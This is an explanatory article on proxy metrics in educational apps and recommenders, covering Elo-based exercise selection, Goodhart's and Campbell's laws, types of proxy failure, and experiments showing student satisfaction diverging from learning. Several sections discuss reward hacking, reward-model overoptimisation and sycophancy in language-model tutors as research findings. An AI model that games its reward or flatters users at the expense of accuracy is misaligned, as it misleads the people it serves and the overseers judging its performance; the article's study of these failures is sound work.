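# Proxy metrics and learning outcomes in educational and recommender systems

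## What adaptive systems measure and what learning is

Adaptive learning software adjusts exercises, hints and pace to each user. Recommender systems rank videos, courses or other items by how likely a user is to choose them. Both depend on measurements, but what people learn, which matters most in education, can seldom be observed when the software has to act. Designers therefore rely on proxy metrics, which are measurable quantities used in place of goals that are harder to measure. Examples include star ratings and, as a proxy for learning, minutes of practice. The proxy and the goal often rise together, but sometimes the link between them breaks down once a company or an algorithm optimizes for the proxy. This is called proxy failure.

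### A maths app and its loop

Math Garden, a practice site for schoolchildren that opened in 2008, is popular in the Netherlands and belongs to a group of three sites called Prowise Learn. Vermeiren, Kruis and colleagues (2025) report in *Psychometrics of an Elo-based large-scale online learning system* that the group has about 160,000 exercises and receives about a million answers a day. A child picks a game, such as multiplication, and gets ten exercises in a row. Before each exercise, the software has to select one that suits the child.

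The method comes from chess, where Arpad Elo devised a way of rating players by their wins and losses. *Steering Recommendations and Visualising Its Impact* (2023), a study of adolescents' trust in e-learning platforms, explains the version for schools. Each learner has a rating, and so does each exercise. A higher rating means more mastery in a learner and more difficulty in an exercise. The gap between the two gives the expected chance of a correct answer:

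P = 1 / (1 + e^(d − a))

Here a is the learner's rating and d the exercise's. Equal ratings give a chance of 50%. A learner who stands 1.1 points above the exercise has a 75% chance, and one who stands 2.2 points above it has a 90% chance. After the answer, the software changes both ratings:

new a = a + K × (result − P)

new d = d − K × (result − P)

The result is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and K sets how far a single answer moves the ratings. Suppose K is 0.2 and the child's estimated chance of answering correctly was 75%. A correct answer raises the child's rating by 0.05, and a wrong one lowers it by 0.15. If the estimate was right, the child gives three correct answers for every wrong one and the changes cancel out. The rating climbs only when the child does better than the formula predicted. *Balancing stability and flexibility* (Vermeiren, Hofman and colleagues,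 2026) explains that with a small K the rating lags behind a child who is improving fast, and with a large K it jumps about. Math Garden also takes response time into account.

The system logs each answer, computes the ratings, selects the next exercise, and repeats. Its only input is practice performance, meaning how well a learner does during instruction with whatever help is available. A rating can rise because a child has understood multiplication, but it can also rise because the child has got used to the game.

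People, not the formula, decide how hard the exercises should be. An adaptive test works best with questions that the test-taker has a 50% chance of answering correctly, since those give the most information. Vermeiren and colleagues report in the 2025 paper that designers of practice software consider 50% too discouraging and usually aim for 75% or more. *Computer Adaptive Practice for a Foundation Mathematics Course* describes a quiz tool that also aims for 75%. Math Garden lets children choose between 90%, 75% and 60%, and awards more virtual coins at the harder settings. The 2025 paper supports adaptive selection with the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn best from tasks slightly beyond their present ability. But that idea doesn't specify a percentage, and an exercise that a child gets right 90% of the time is hardly beyond the child's ability, so the higher targets rest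 on a judgement about motivation.

Designers also change the product itself, in a slower loop around this one. They alter a time limit, the value of a coin or the target of 75%, compare the new version with the old, and keep the one that does better on whichever signal they are comparing.

### The signals that companies record

Engagement signals record use, such as clicks, minutes, sessions or return visits. Completion signals record that someone finished a lesson, level or course. Satisfaction signals record a user's stated approval, such as a rating, survey answer or thumbs-up. Google's product teams use a list called HEART, which *Designing Data-Informed Intelligent Systems to Create Positive Impact* (Lomas, Patel and Forlizzi, 2021) expands as happiness, engagement, adoption, retention and task success. "Retention" there means that users come back, but in the psychology of learning it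 means that knowledge stays in memory. An app can have high retention in one sense and low retention in the other.

These signals arrive within seconds or days and cost almost nothing to collect, because the software already logs most of them. They are also closely tied to revenue, since a user who stays can renew a subscription or see another advertisement. The commercial incentive to improve learning is weaker. Lomas and colleagues argue that better outcomes alone are unlikely to sell more of a digital curriculum. They acknowledge that they wanted their own maths game to produce learning, but found this hard to measure and accepted engagement as an early indicator.

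Adaptive systems measure engagement partly for commercial reasons, but also because a learner who gives up on an app learns nothing more from it. The 2025 paper on Math Garden cites completion rates as low as 10% in online courses and names lack of engagement as a prominent cause of drop-out. Engagement is a plausible proxy for learning because learning from software requires some engagement.

### Learning outcomes and how to test for them

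A learning outcome is what a person can still do later, or in a new setting, because of the teaching. Retention is being able to do it later, as when a child who could multiply fractions in March can still do it in May. Transfer is being able to do it in a new setting, as when the same child uses fractions to adjust a recipe, without the game's pictures and prompts. A learning outcome includes only what the teaching caused, since children get better at arithmetic over a school year whatever app they use.

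Researchers usually give a pre-test before teaching starts, to find out what people already know, and a post-test when it ends. A post-test given the same afternoon also measures what people remember only because they have just seen it. A delayed test, given after a gap and without the help available during practice, comes closer to measuring the outcome defined above. It is also slow and expensive, and many users of a free app will never take it. A company that cannot wait may look for a surrogate, an early measurement that predicts the effect of a change on a later outcome. Evidence is needed to show whether minutes or completions can serve as surrogates.

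Tests differ in length and difficulty, so researchers express results as effect sizes in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. If one group averages 72 points and another 70, and each has a standard deviation of 10, the effect size is 0.2. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of that size moves a child from the middle of the class to about the 58th percentile. By comparison, Lomas and colleagues put the achievement gap between rich and poor children in the United States at 1.2 standard deviations. The same two-point difference gives a larger effect size in a group whose scores are closer together, so effect sizes from a selective course and a mixed classroom are not directly comparable.

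### Experiments, bandits and collaborative filtering

In a randomised experiment, which software companies call an A/B test, chance decides whether each user gets version A or version B. With enough people, the two groups start out alike on average in ability, motivation and everything else, so a later difference larger than chance would produce comes from the version. The company then gives everyone the version with the better numbers. Random assignment makes the comparison fair but doesn't affect which numbers the company chooses to compare, so a test that compares minutes of use is reliable only about minutes of use.

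A bandit algorithm automates the decision by trying several options, tracking the reward each one earns, and shifting users toward those with the highest measured reward, while still occasionally trying the others. If the reward is a test score six weeks later, the algorithm has nothing to act on until then, whereas minutes of play are available the same day. The need for quick feedback therefore pushes designers toward engagement signals even when they care about learning. This risks reward misspecification, which means giving a learning algorithm a reward that does not match what its designers want.

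Collaborative filtering recommends items that people with similar histories used or liked. If two students have watched the same five statistics videos and one of them went on to a sixth, the system recommends the sixth to the other. In its basic form, the method needs no information about what a video teaches or what a student already knows, so it is easy to apply to any catalogue. This also means the recommendation doesn't depend on whether the first student learned anything from the sixth video.

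### Where the worry about targets comes from

The best-known warning about proxies concerned monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation, and each chose the measure of money that had so far had the steadiest relationship with incomes. *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), the reprint of a 1975 conference paper, examined Britain's troubled experience with a new monetary policy after 1971. At that conference, held by the Reserve Bank of Australia, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that any observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

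*Goodhart’s law* (2018), a first-person account in Goodhart's voice that a central-banking blog reposted without a byline, reports that many of these relationships had broken down by 1975. The breakdown looked most extreme in the measures that the banks had chosen as targets. The same years brought an oil shock, a jump in inflation and a property boom and bust, so targeting may not have been the only cause. The account calls the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation, so although there was a pattern behind it, the name "law" overstates the evidence.

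Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, came to a similar view from evaluating social programmes. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976; a version dates from May 1974), he warned that the more heavily officials use a number to make decisions, the more people will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the work it is meant to monitor. In one of his examples, private contractors in Texarkana taught disadvantaged children with teaching machines, and their pay depended on each pupil's gain on an achievement test. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test until an outside evaluator found out. Campbell wrote that achievement tests may be good indicators under normal teaching, but that when scores become the goal, the tests "lose their value as indicators of educational status" and distort the teaching as well. Lomas and colleagues misattribute this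 passage to Goodhart.

Campbell also described how Soviet factories with a target for total weight made the largest nails they could, while those with a target for the number of items made the smallest, because small nails were easiest to make. Similarly, an app that counts completed exercises can raise its count by giving students short, easy ones.

The wording that most people now quote is more recent and comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about the growth of auditing in British universities. Strathern (1997), in *‘Improving ratings’*, drew on Keith Hoskin, who had already broadened Goodhart's remark beyond monetary policy. FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart’s Law* gives her sentence, which refers to examination performance: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". People still use it under Goodhart's name. Thomas (2026), in *I Don’t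 Want a Learning Dashboard for My Child*, does so to argue against quantifying children's progress, with standardised testing in Texas as the main example.

Campbell and Strathern both had tests in mind, so a designer who replaces minutes with test scores still faces the same problem. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) says that Campbell arguably had the idea first, and distinguishes four mechanisms that the slogan covers.

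### Softening and useful simplification

A company can often improve its signals by asking less of the learner. Softening means improving them this way, through easier tasks, more help or weaker correction, without any gain in learning. In tutors built on language models, weaker correction can take the form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

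Giving a child easier exercises can be good teaching. Suppose a child using a maths app fails most subtractions that involve borrowing. The app goes back to tens and units for a week and then returns to borrowing, and on a delayed test the child can do it. Another child already gets three in four of these problems right. The app gives this child the easier exercises too, because children who get them play longer, and six weeks later the child can do no more than before. The two children's logs may look much the same, with more correct answers and longer sessions. Distinguishing the two cases requires a delayed test, preferably in an experiment that also measures what similar children learned from the harder exercises.

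In mastery learning, a method that the educational researcher Benjamin Bloom studied, teachers give a great deal of extra help without lowering the standard. The class takes a short test every two or three weeks. Students who miss something get a new explanation or work through it with classmates, and then take a parallel test. Some students need more time than others, and their test results determine when the help can stop. In Bloom's experiments, as Lomas and colleagues summarise them, over 70% of students in mastery classes and over 90% of those with personal tutors reached a level that only 20% reached under conventional teaching. If scores are bell-shaped with equal spread, those shares correspond to gains of about 1.4 and 2.1 standard deviations. Both gains exceed the gap between rich and poor children, which is a reason to doubt that they are typical.

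Drop-out complicates the comparison between easier and harder versions of an app. Suppose the harder version teaches more per hour, but half of its users leave in the first week. A delayed test of those who remain will overstate how well it teaches, because people who stay with a difficult course tend to be more able and determined. A fair comparison includes everyone randomly assigned to each version, even those who quit. The easier version may then come out ahead because more people kept practising, in which case making the app easier was a useful simplification even though each exercise taught less. If the two versions come out equal, the easier one counts as softening by the definition above. It may still be the better product if children enjoy it more, so long as nobody presents the extra minutes as extra learning.

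## How optimising a proxy loses the goal

Optimising a proxy can fail to achieve the goal in several ways, which often occur together, and a remedy for one may not help with another. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four types of failure: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The first two can occur when someone simply chooses among options by their scores. Causal failure can occur when someone acts on the system to raise a score, and adversarial failure requires another party with its own aims.

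### Regressional: picking winners on a noisy measure

Suppose a company has many versions of a fractions lesson and ranks them by M, the average rating from pupils. Part of M reflects L, how much the lesson teaches. The rest, E, reflects everything else that pupils enjoy or dislike, such as the cartoon fox who presents it:

M = L + E

Zero stands for an average lesson on each scale. Let L and E be independent and follow bell curves, with a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 1 for L and 3 for E. The variance of M is then 4, and L supplies a quarter of it. For bell curves, the best estimate of L scales M down by that share:

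expected L, given M = m, is m × 1/(1 + 3) = m/4

A lesson that scores 4 points above average probably teaches only about 1 point more than average, with the other 3 points coming from something other than teaching. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this gap unavoidable with any inexact measure.

Choosing the top scorer is still the right decision. The best-rated of 10 lessons has an expected M of about 3.1 and an expected L of about 0.8. For the best-rated of 1,000, the figures are about 6.5 and 1.6. *Photons = Tokens* (2026), which compares Goodhart's law with the uncertainty principle in physics, gives the general rule that the real gain is a fixed share of the measured gain, equal to the square of the correlation between proxy and goal. The share here is a quarter because the correlation is 0.5. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, consider this the easiest of the four problems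 to overcome, because anyone who knows the two variances can discount the score. Discounting corrects the forecast of L, but finding better lessons requires a better measure.

This reassuring result depends on the bell curves. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied the same sum with other kinds of error. They found that measure and goal are negatively correlated among the top scores if the error follows a power law, which makes extreme values much more common, and has a heavier tail than the goal. Minutes of use could plausibly have errors like this. A few lessons may have enormous totals because pupils left their tablets on, and a ranking by minutes would put those lessons first regardless of what they taught. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes three cases. In the benign case, the goal has the heavier tail and selection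 keeps working. In the weak case, further selection becomes useless, and in the strong case it does harm.

The independence assumption is also doubtful, since a fox that pupils love may distract them from the fractions. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a formal treatment that doesn't assume independence.

### Extremal: pushing a measure past its range

A school might notice that pupils who practise for 20 minutes a day do better than those who practise for 10, and so set two hours a day. This is the extremal route, in which optimisation pushes the proxy to values where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. According to Manheim and Garrabrant, the relationship may have been only an approximation that worked in the observed range, or a different process may take over beyond some boundary. Demski and Garrabrant compare the problem to extrapolation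 and think it is harder to foresee than regressional error because the change can be sharp.

An invented model shows how this could happen when a designer sets the difficulty of an app. Let difficulty d run from 0 (trivial) to 1 (hopeless). Users stay longer when the exercises are easier:

minutes of use: T = 20(1 − 0.5d)

They learn nothing from exercises that are trivial or hopeless, and learn fastest halfway between:

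learning per minute: r = 4d(1 − d)

Total learning is T times r.

| Difficulty d | Minutes T | Learning per minute r | Total learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 18.0 | 0.64 | 11.5 |
| 0.42 | 15.8 | 0.98 | 15.4 |
| 0.5 | 15.0 | 1.00 | 15.0 |
| 0.8 | 12.0 | 0.64 | 7.7 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 0 | 0 |

A designer who maximises minutes chooses d = 0 and gets 20 minutes with no learning. Maximising the rate of learning gives d = 0.5 and 15 units of learning. The total, 80d(1 − d)(1 − 0.5d), is highest where its slope is zero, so 1 − 3d + 1.5d² = 0, which gives d of about 0.42 and a total of about 15.4 units.

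Minutes alone are therefore a bad guide, although making the app somewhat easier can increase learning. When difficulty drops from 0.5 to 0.42, each minute teaches slightly less, but users stay about 46 seconds longer and learn more overall. That change is a useful simplification. Any reduction below 0.42 is softening, which adds minutes but reduces learning. A company might not notice when it passes 0.42. If it starts at 0.8 and makes the app slightly easier each month, minutes and learning rise together for a long time, and delayed tests from those months would support using minutes as a proxy.

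Much of this result depends on the formulas chosen. The total is zero at d = 0 only because r is zero there; if easy repetition teaches something, maximising minutes loses less learning. How much easing helps depends on how strongly difficulty drives users away, which experiments with a number-line game have examined. If difficulty had no effect on minutes, the best setting would be 0.5. If the hardest setting made everyone quit immediately, so that T = 20(1 − d), the best setting would be one third. The gain from easing is also small, at under 3%. The model covers a single session, treats all learners alike and counts the last minute as equal to the first, so it does not account for fatigue or for who comes back the next day.

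### Causal: raising a measure without its cause

Pupils who complete many lessons tend to do well on later tests, partly because motivated pupils do both. Suppose an app starts marking a lesson as complete after one question instead of ten. Completions jump, but pupils are no more motivated than before and have had less practice. An A/B test that compares completions would still favour the new rule. In Manheim and Garrabrant's plainest example of the causal route, a teacher alters test scores, which changes the measure but not what pupils have learned.

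They also describe a less obvious case, in which two tests correlate partly because some students are good at taking tests. If a teacher then trains everyone in test-taking, differences in that skill no longer link the scores, and the correlation will probably drop. The students need not be worse off, but a score on one test now predicts the other less well. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give an example from language models. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers run longer. A system that selects for length will then get longer answers that are no better.

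### Adversarial: when someone else has a stake

The Texarkana case was adversarial because the contractors' pay depended on the test scores. Manheim and Garrabrant call such cases cobra effects, after a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed the snakes. In other adversarial cases, people who already have their own aims exploit a measure that someone else has chosen. A course author who knows that an online marketplace ranks courses by early ratings can put a flattering quiz just before the rating screen. Learners can exploit measures too, for example when a child who wants the coins in a maths app hands the tablet to an older sister.

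In the regressional case, the correlation doesn't collapse, since it stays at 0.5 across all lessons however the company chooses among them. The adversarial case works largely through the other three categories. Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that their categories do not match what Goodhart and Campbell originally discussed. The classification is still useful for choosing a response, because a more precise measure helps against noise but does little against an author who knows how the ranking works.

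### Rewards that leave something out

Designers usually want several things and reward only some of them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when this becomes harmful. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but a limited resource forces trade-offs between them. A machine increases, step by step, a reward that depends on only some of these attributes.

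Their example is a recommender whose designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being equally. The sum of the four attributes' squares is capped at 100 to represent users' limited attention. The reward counts only revenue and engagement quality. If, for illustration, these two start at 1 and the other two at 7, the four total 16. As the recommender shifts attention to the rewarded pair, the total rises to 20, when all four are at 5. It then falls, returning to 16 when the rewarded pair are at 7 and the others at 1, and ending at about 14.1 when diversity and well-being reach zero. The reward rises throughout, from 2 to about 14.1.

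Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles, every unrewarded attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it further to get more of something rewarded. A second theorem shows that the person's loss has no limit under two conditions. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, which follows from diminishing returns on each attribute and some technical conditions. The second is that some unrewarded attribute can fall low enough. The result then holds for any starting point, any incomplete choice of attributes and any optimisation method.

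The unlimited loss is less of a concern for a maths app, because the amount a lesson teaches can hardly fall far below zero. Larger losses would have to come from something that can fall further, such as a pupil's sleep or willingness to study. The first theorem applies more directly. If minutes and completions compete with retention for the same half hour, and only the first two are rewarded, retention will drift towards its minimum.

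One remedy is to forbid the machine to change any unrewarded attribute, so that every gain in reward is a real gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that this is hard when the list of attributes is long or unknown, and for retention it would require the measurement the designers wanted to avoid. Another is to let people revise the reward regularly, so that it covers whatever matters most at the time. This guarantees improvement only if the machine wastes nothing and changes things slowly compared with the pace of revision. Combining the two remedies leads to the best attainable state, given well-behaved preferences and constraints. In the recommender example, the designers would stop trying to raise revenue once it reached 5.

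### Hackable rewards

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume a particular kind of trade-off. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked more generally when raising a proxy can never lower the true reward. They compare policies, which are rules for choosing actions. Two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if one policy in the set scores strictly higher than another on the first reward and strictly lower on the second.

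Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A reward that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because it never ranks a less valuable set of rooms above a more valuable one. Counting only the attic makes the reward hackable, because cleaning the attic then ranks above cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth twice as much together. Ignoring differences in value can also be safe or unsafe, depending on their size. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a reward of 1 for each room causes no such reversal. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same reward ranks the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone.

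The main theorem states that if the set includes every policy that chooses actions at random, whatever the probabilities, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same score. The difficulty model illustrates why randomness matters. Between d = 0.42 and d = 1, minutes and total learning put every setting in the same order, but a company that stays in this range can still raise minutes and lower learning by mixing settings. If the app gives half its users d = 0.42 and the other half d = 1, they average 12.9 minutes and 7.7 units of learning. That is more time but less learning than if everyone gets d = 0.75, which averages 12.5 minutes and 9.4 units.

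Limiting the set to policies that score well on the proxy does not restore the guarantee, but limiting it to a finite list can. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any true reward and any finite list of policies that do not all behave the same way, there is an informative, unhackable proxy that is not equivalent to the true reward. A company choosing among six fixed versions of an app has such a list, but the unhackable proxy may not be anything the company records.

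Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts a pair as hackable even if no training process would ever find the policies that make it so. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a looser test. It takes a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some base policy, such as current practice, and counts optimisation as hacking only if the resulting policy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired reward is not hackable in this looser sense. This guarantee still allows a proxy to be optimised too far. A company that moves from d = 0.8 to d = 0.2 passes the test because learning rises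 from 7.7 to 11.5 units, even though an intermediate value of d would have given 15.4.

### A general theory of proxy failure and its critics

These theorems concern machines that follow a reward. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) argues that the same process occurs in economies, brains and evolution. It was published in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* with 20 commentaries and a reply. The dead rats in the title refer to Hanoi in 1902, where French officials paid a bounty first for rat corpses and then for tails. Rats without tails soon appeared in the streets, and some residents began to breed rats. In the article's terms, a regulator (the officials) has a goal (fewer rats) and rewards or selects agents (the residents) according to a proxy (the tails).

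The agents don't have to be people or have intentions. In learning software, the regulator can be the company and the agents can be different versions of a lesson. The company selects the versions that keep users longer, including any that do so by teaching less.

John and colleagues expect pressure towards failure when the proxy has consequences for the agents and there are many ways to raise it without serving the goal. They propose that the more complex the system, the less likely it is that the best way to raise the proxy is also the best way to serve the goal. They acknowledge that nobody has rigorously tested this and that they have no formal model of the unified mechanism.

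They also stress that pressure on a proxy does not always make it fail. Some proxies are directly causally linked to the goal, and some inflate but stay informative, as grades might if every school marked more generously but still ranked its pupils correctly. A firm whose internal targets drift too far from what customers want loses money and has to change them. This constraint is weak in education if, as Lomas and colleagues suspect, better learning does little to sell a curriculum.

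Several commentators disputed how general the theory is. Nonacs, writing on ecology, denied that two of its biological examples are failures. A peahen that picks a showy mate has showy sons, who attract mates in turn, so the showy tail serves her goal. Pernu similarly argued that addiction is a success for the brain's dopamine system. John and colleagues replied that failure always depends on the choice of regulator and goal. This is reasonable, but it makes the general claim hard to refute, because almost any failure becomes a success under another goal. In education the problem is manageable if people fix the goal in advance, so that a company that promises fluency in fractions cannot later claim that its goal was minutes of use.

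Burns objected that rules of thumb also rely on proxies but do not fail through feedback, perhaps because the regulator and the agent want the same thing. A pupil who times her own practice because she wants to learn has little reason to leave the timer running after she stops practising. If Burns is right, using a proxy is not enough to cause the failure the theory describes.

Kapeller and colleagues pointed out that proxies can fail for reasons unrelated to optimisation. John and colleagues accepted this and now distinguish closed failure, in which pursuing a proxy makes it a worse measure, from open failure, in which the proxy was poor for other reasons. A low correlation between course ratings and learning is therefore not enough to show closed failure. That would take evidence from before and after the ratings began to matter. Relying more heavily on a proxy makes closed failure worse,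 but John and colleagues argue that it may still help in open failure.

### When a proxy stays useful

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states formally that a positive correlation between proxy and goal in one setting does not imply that maximising the proxy also maximises the goal. It adds that not every proxy becomes harmful and that stronger optimisation does not always reduce performance. It recommends validating a proxy under the pressures it will face. In the difficulty model, this means giving delayed tests to users at d = 0.3 before moving everyone there, since results from 0.8 are weak evidence of what happens at 0.3.

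How strongly a system optimises a proxy matters as much as how good the proxy is. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies a machine that pursues a fixed reward based only on outcomes. Under the paper's conditions, a sufficiently capable machine produces catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want, while random or simple behaviour is safe. Limiting the machine's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and yields valuable results. The paper is about superintelligent systems, whereas an app that compares two colour schemes by minutes of use is a very weak optimiser. Minutes of use becomes a riskier proxy when an algorithm can rewrite every exercise for every user.

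Even a small error in a reward can cause severe misalignment. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a case where this happens because a reward learned from human choices doesn't quite separate what people want from what usually leads to it. Tutoring systems that learn from users' approval could have the same flaw if users approve of whatever feels like progress.

According to John and colleagues, economists who study pay have concluded that the easier a measure is to distort, the less pay should depend on it, which helps to explain why so many firms pay fixed wages. A platform could likewise give ratings a small weight in its rankings instead of sorting by them alone. Haig, another commentator, suggested that students may strive harder for excellence when they do not know exactly how their work will be judged. Vague criteria are harder to game, though they give honest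 students less guidance.

Companies can also monitor a proxy while they use it. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning models, tracks the correlation between proxy and true reward over a moving window and treats a drift towards zero as a warning. To do the same, a learning app would have to keep giving delayed tests to at least a sample of users. The warning can be false. In the fractions example, the correlation between rating and learning is 0.5 across all lessons but about 0.23 among the top-rated tenth, because those lessons have similar ratings. They still teach 0.88 standard deviations more than the average lesson. A company that watched only the correlation might drop a proxy that was still helping, so it also needs to check whether average scores on the delayed test are rising.

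## Student satisfaction and what students learn

Universities asked students to rate their teachers long before apps had star ratings and chatbots had thumbs-up buttons. Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, date the practice to the 1920s. It spread across the United States in the late 1960s and early 1970s, and nearly all North American colleges now use it. Researchers have therefore had decades to compare these satisfaction ratings with exam results. They have also run experiments on what influences the ratings, which partly reflect students' impressions of having learned something.

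### An active class and a polished lecture

*Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) tested that impression in introductory physics courses at Harvard, once in the autumn and once in the spring. In the twelfth week of the semester, students were randomly assigned to two rooms, each with an instructor they had not met. For a 90-minute class on static equilibrium, instructor A used active learning, in which students work on problems themselves, while instructor B lectured. The instructors swapped methods for the next class, on fluids, so every student experienced both. Of 157 students, 149 completed the study.

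Everyone got the same handout, slides and sample problems. The main difference was whether students tried a problem before they saw how to solve it. In the lecture, the instructor solved the problems and students filled in the answers. In the active class, students first tried each problem in small groups while the instructor walked around helping, and then saw the same full solution. The instructor still spent about half of the active class explaining.

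At the end of each class, students rated four statements, including "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class", and then took a test of 12 multiple-choice questions. A researcher who had not seen the slides wrote the tests from a list of learning objectives, and the instructors did not see the tests. Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher after the active class than after the lecture, but their feeling of learning was 0.56 lower. If both measures follow a bell curve, an average student in the active class would be at about the 68th percentile of the lecture group's test scores and about the 29th percentile of its feeling of learning. The results were similar for both topics. Students also gave the lecturers higher ratings and were more eager to have all their physics classes taught by lecture.

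Deslauriers and colleagues call this a negative correlation, but the experiment shows only that changing the teaching method moved average test scores and the average feeling of learning in opposite directions. Within each class, the students who felt they had learned most may still have learned most. The feeling of learning predicted test scores better among students who already knew more physics. The test also came minutes after the teaching, so it did not measure retention. In The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning*, Deslauriers says that students of a superstar lecturer will not remember the material an hour later, but the experiment did not test this.

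The researchers interviewed 17 of the students. Fifteen found the active class disjointed, 14 described frustration or confusion, and 10 worried that nobody would correct their mistakes. None complained about working in groups. After seeing the results of the experiment, 14 said these would affect how they studied.

An instructor then taught a semester-long course with the same active method and spent 20 minutes near the start explaining the gap between how much students feel they learn and how much they actually learn. At the end, over 65% of the students said their view of active learning had improved significantly, and 75% said the talk had helped. The talk's effect is hard to judge without a comparison group that missed it, because students may come to like active learning over a semester anyway. Their answers also don't show that they had become better judges of their own learning.

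Not every study finds this gap. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* reports another randomised experiment in which students tried both methods, and these medical students felt they learned more in the active sessions. The paper suggests that they may be better at judging their learning because they already had a degree and a year of medical school. Allen and Baughman (2016), in *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge*, compared a statistics workshop in which students analysed data from their own experiment with one that used a ready-made dataset. Students in the active version had more knowledge and confidence but were not more satisfied, though only 39 students completed the questionnaire.

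Evidence from ordinary courses is closer to the Harvard result. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports that 77% of students in courses with little group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 67.5% in courses with a lot of it. Students were not randomly assigned to these courses, so other differences between the courses may explain part of the gap. Much may depend on how well the instructor runs the activities, as the paper's title indicates.

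### Why a fluent lecture feels like learning

People judge their own learning partly by how easily they can follow the material. This is often a good guide, because familiar material is easier to follow, but it misleads when the speaker is the reason the material seems easy. A student watching a clear solution can follow each step without having to choose any of them. If the same student gets stuck solving the problem alone, they notice the gaps in their understanding and may conclude that they are learning little, even when the struggle is improving their later memory, which psychologists call a "desirable difficulty". Beginners are especially likely to rely on ease because they lack the knowledge to check their understanding in other ways.

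The Harvard data fit this account. Students who rated the instructor as effective scored 0.51 standard deviations higher on feeling of learning, and once the researchers controlled for that rating, the teaching method made no significant difference to feeling of learning. In interviews, students took "effective" to mean mainly clear, organised and smooth. But students gave both ratings at the same time, so liking the class in general could have raised both.

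*Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning* reports a cleaner test, in which only the delivery varied. The same instructor gave one lecture with gestures, a lively voice and well-placed pauses, and gave it again hunched over a podium, reading from notes in a monotone with awkward pauses. Participants rated the fluent version higher and estimated that they had learned more from it. The groups' scores on a memory test did not differ immediately after the lecture, or after a day in a second experiment.

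Later results support the effect on ratings more strongly than the effect on confidence. Carpenter et al., in *The Effect of Instructor Fluency on Students' Perceptions of Instructors*, again found that students rated a fluent instructor higher, with no consistent difference in test scores. Students were not more confident overall after the fluent lecture, but in one experiment, those who based their confidence on the instructor were more likely to be overconfident after it.

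In these experiments, polish raised ratings without teaching students anything, like the cartoon fox in the fractions lesson, but it didn't reduce learning either. The Harvard lecture taught less because students did not attempt the problems themselves, and a university that pursued ratings would have no reason to bring those attempts back.

### Course ratings and later courses

One way to check course ratings is to see how a teacher's students do in later courses. The comparison is fair only if students can't choose their teachers, since able students may seek out the good ones. The US Air Force Academy assigns students to teachers at random, and *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) used its records on 10,534 students.

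All sections of introductory calculus followed one syllabus and took the same exams. The professors divided the marking by question, so a lenient professor could do little to raise one class's grades. All students then had to take further courses that built on calculus, including engineering, and could not avoid them by dropping the subject. Results in those courses measure both how well students retained calculus and how well they could apply it elsewhere.

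Carrell and West estimated how much each professor raised results in calculus and, separately, in the later courses. On either measure, a professor one standard deviation above average raised results by about 0.05 standard deviations. Professors who raised calculus results more tended to get higher ratings (rank correlation 0.36), but those who raised later results more tended to get lower ratings (rank correlation −0.31). The professor who ranked last for effect on later courses ranked sixth for ratings and seventh for effect on calculus results.

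Senior professors did worse than lecturers when judged by their students' calculus results, but better when judged by results in later courses. All the professors saw the exam in advance, and Carrell and West suggest that the less experienced may have taught more closely to it, though they call this speculation. They also report a rank correlation of −0.68 between professors' effects on calculus and on later courses, but the covariance in their main model implies a correlation of only about −0.15 and is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The finding on ratings is firmer. Professors with better effects on later courses tended to get lower ratings on all six of the questions reported, and the relationship was significant at the 5% level for three questions and at the 10% level for the other three.

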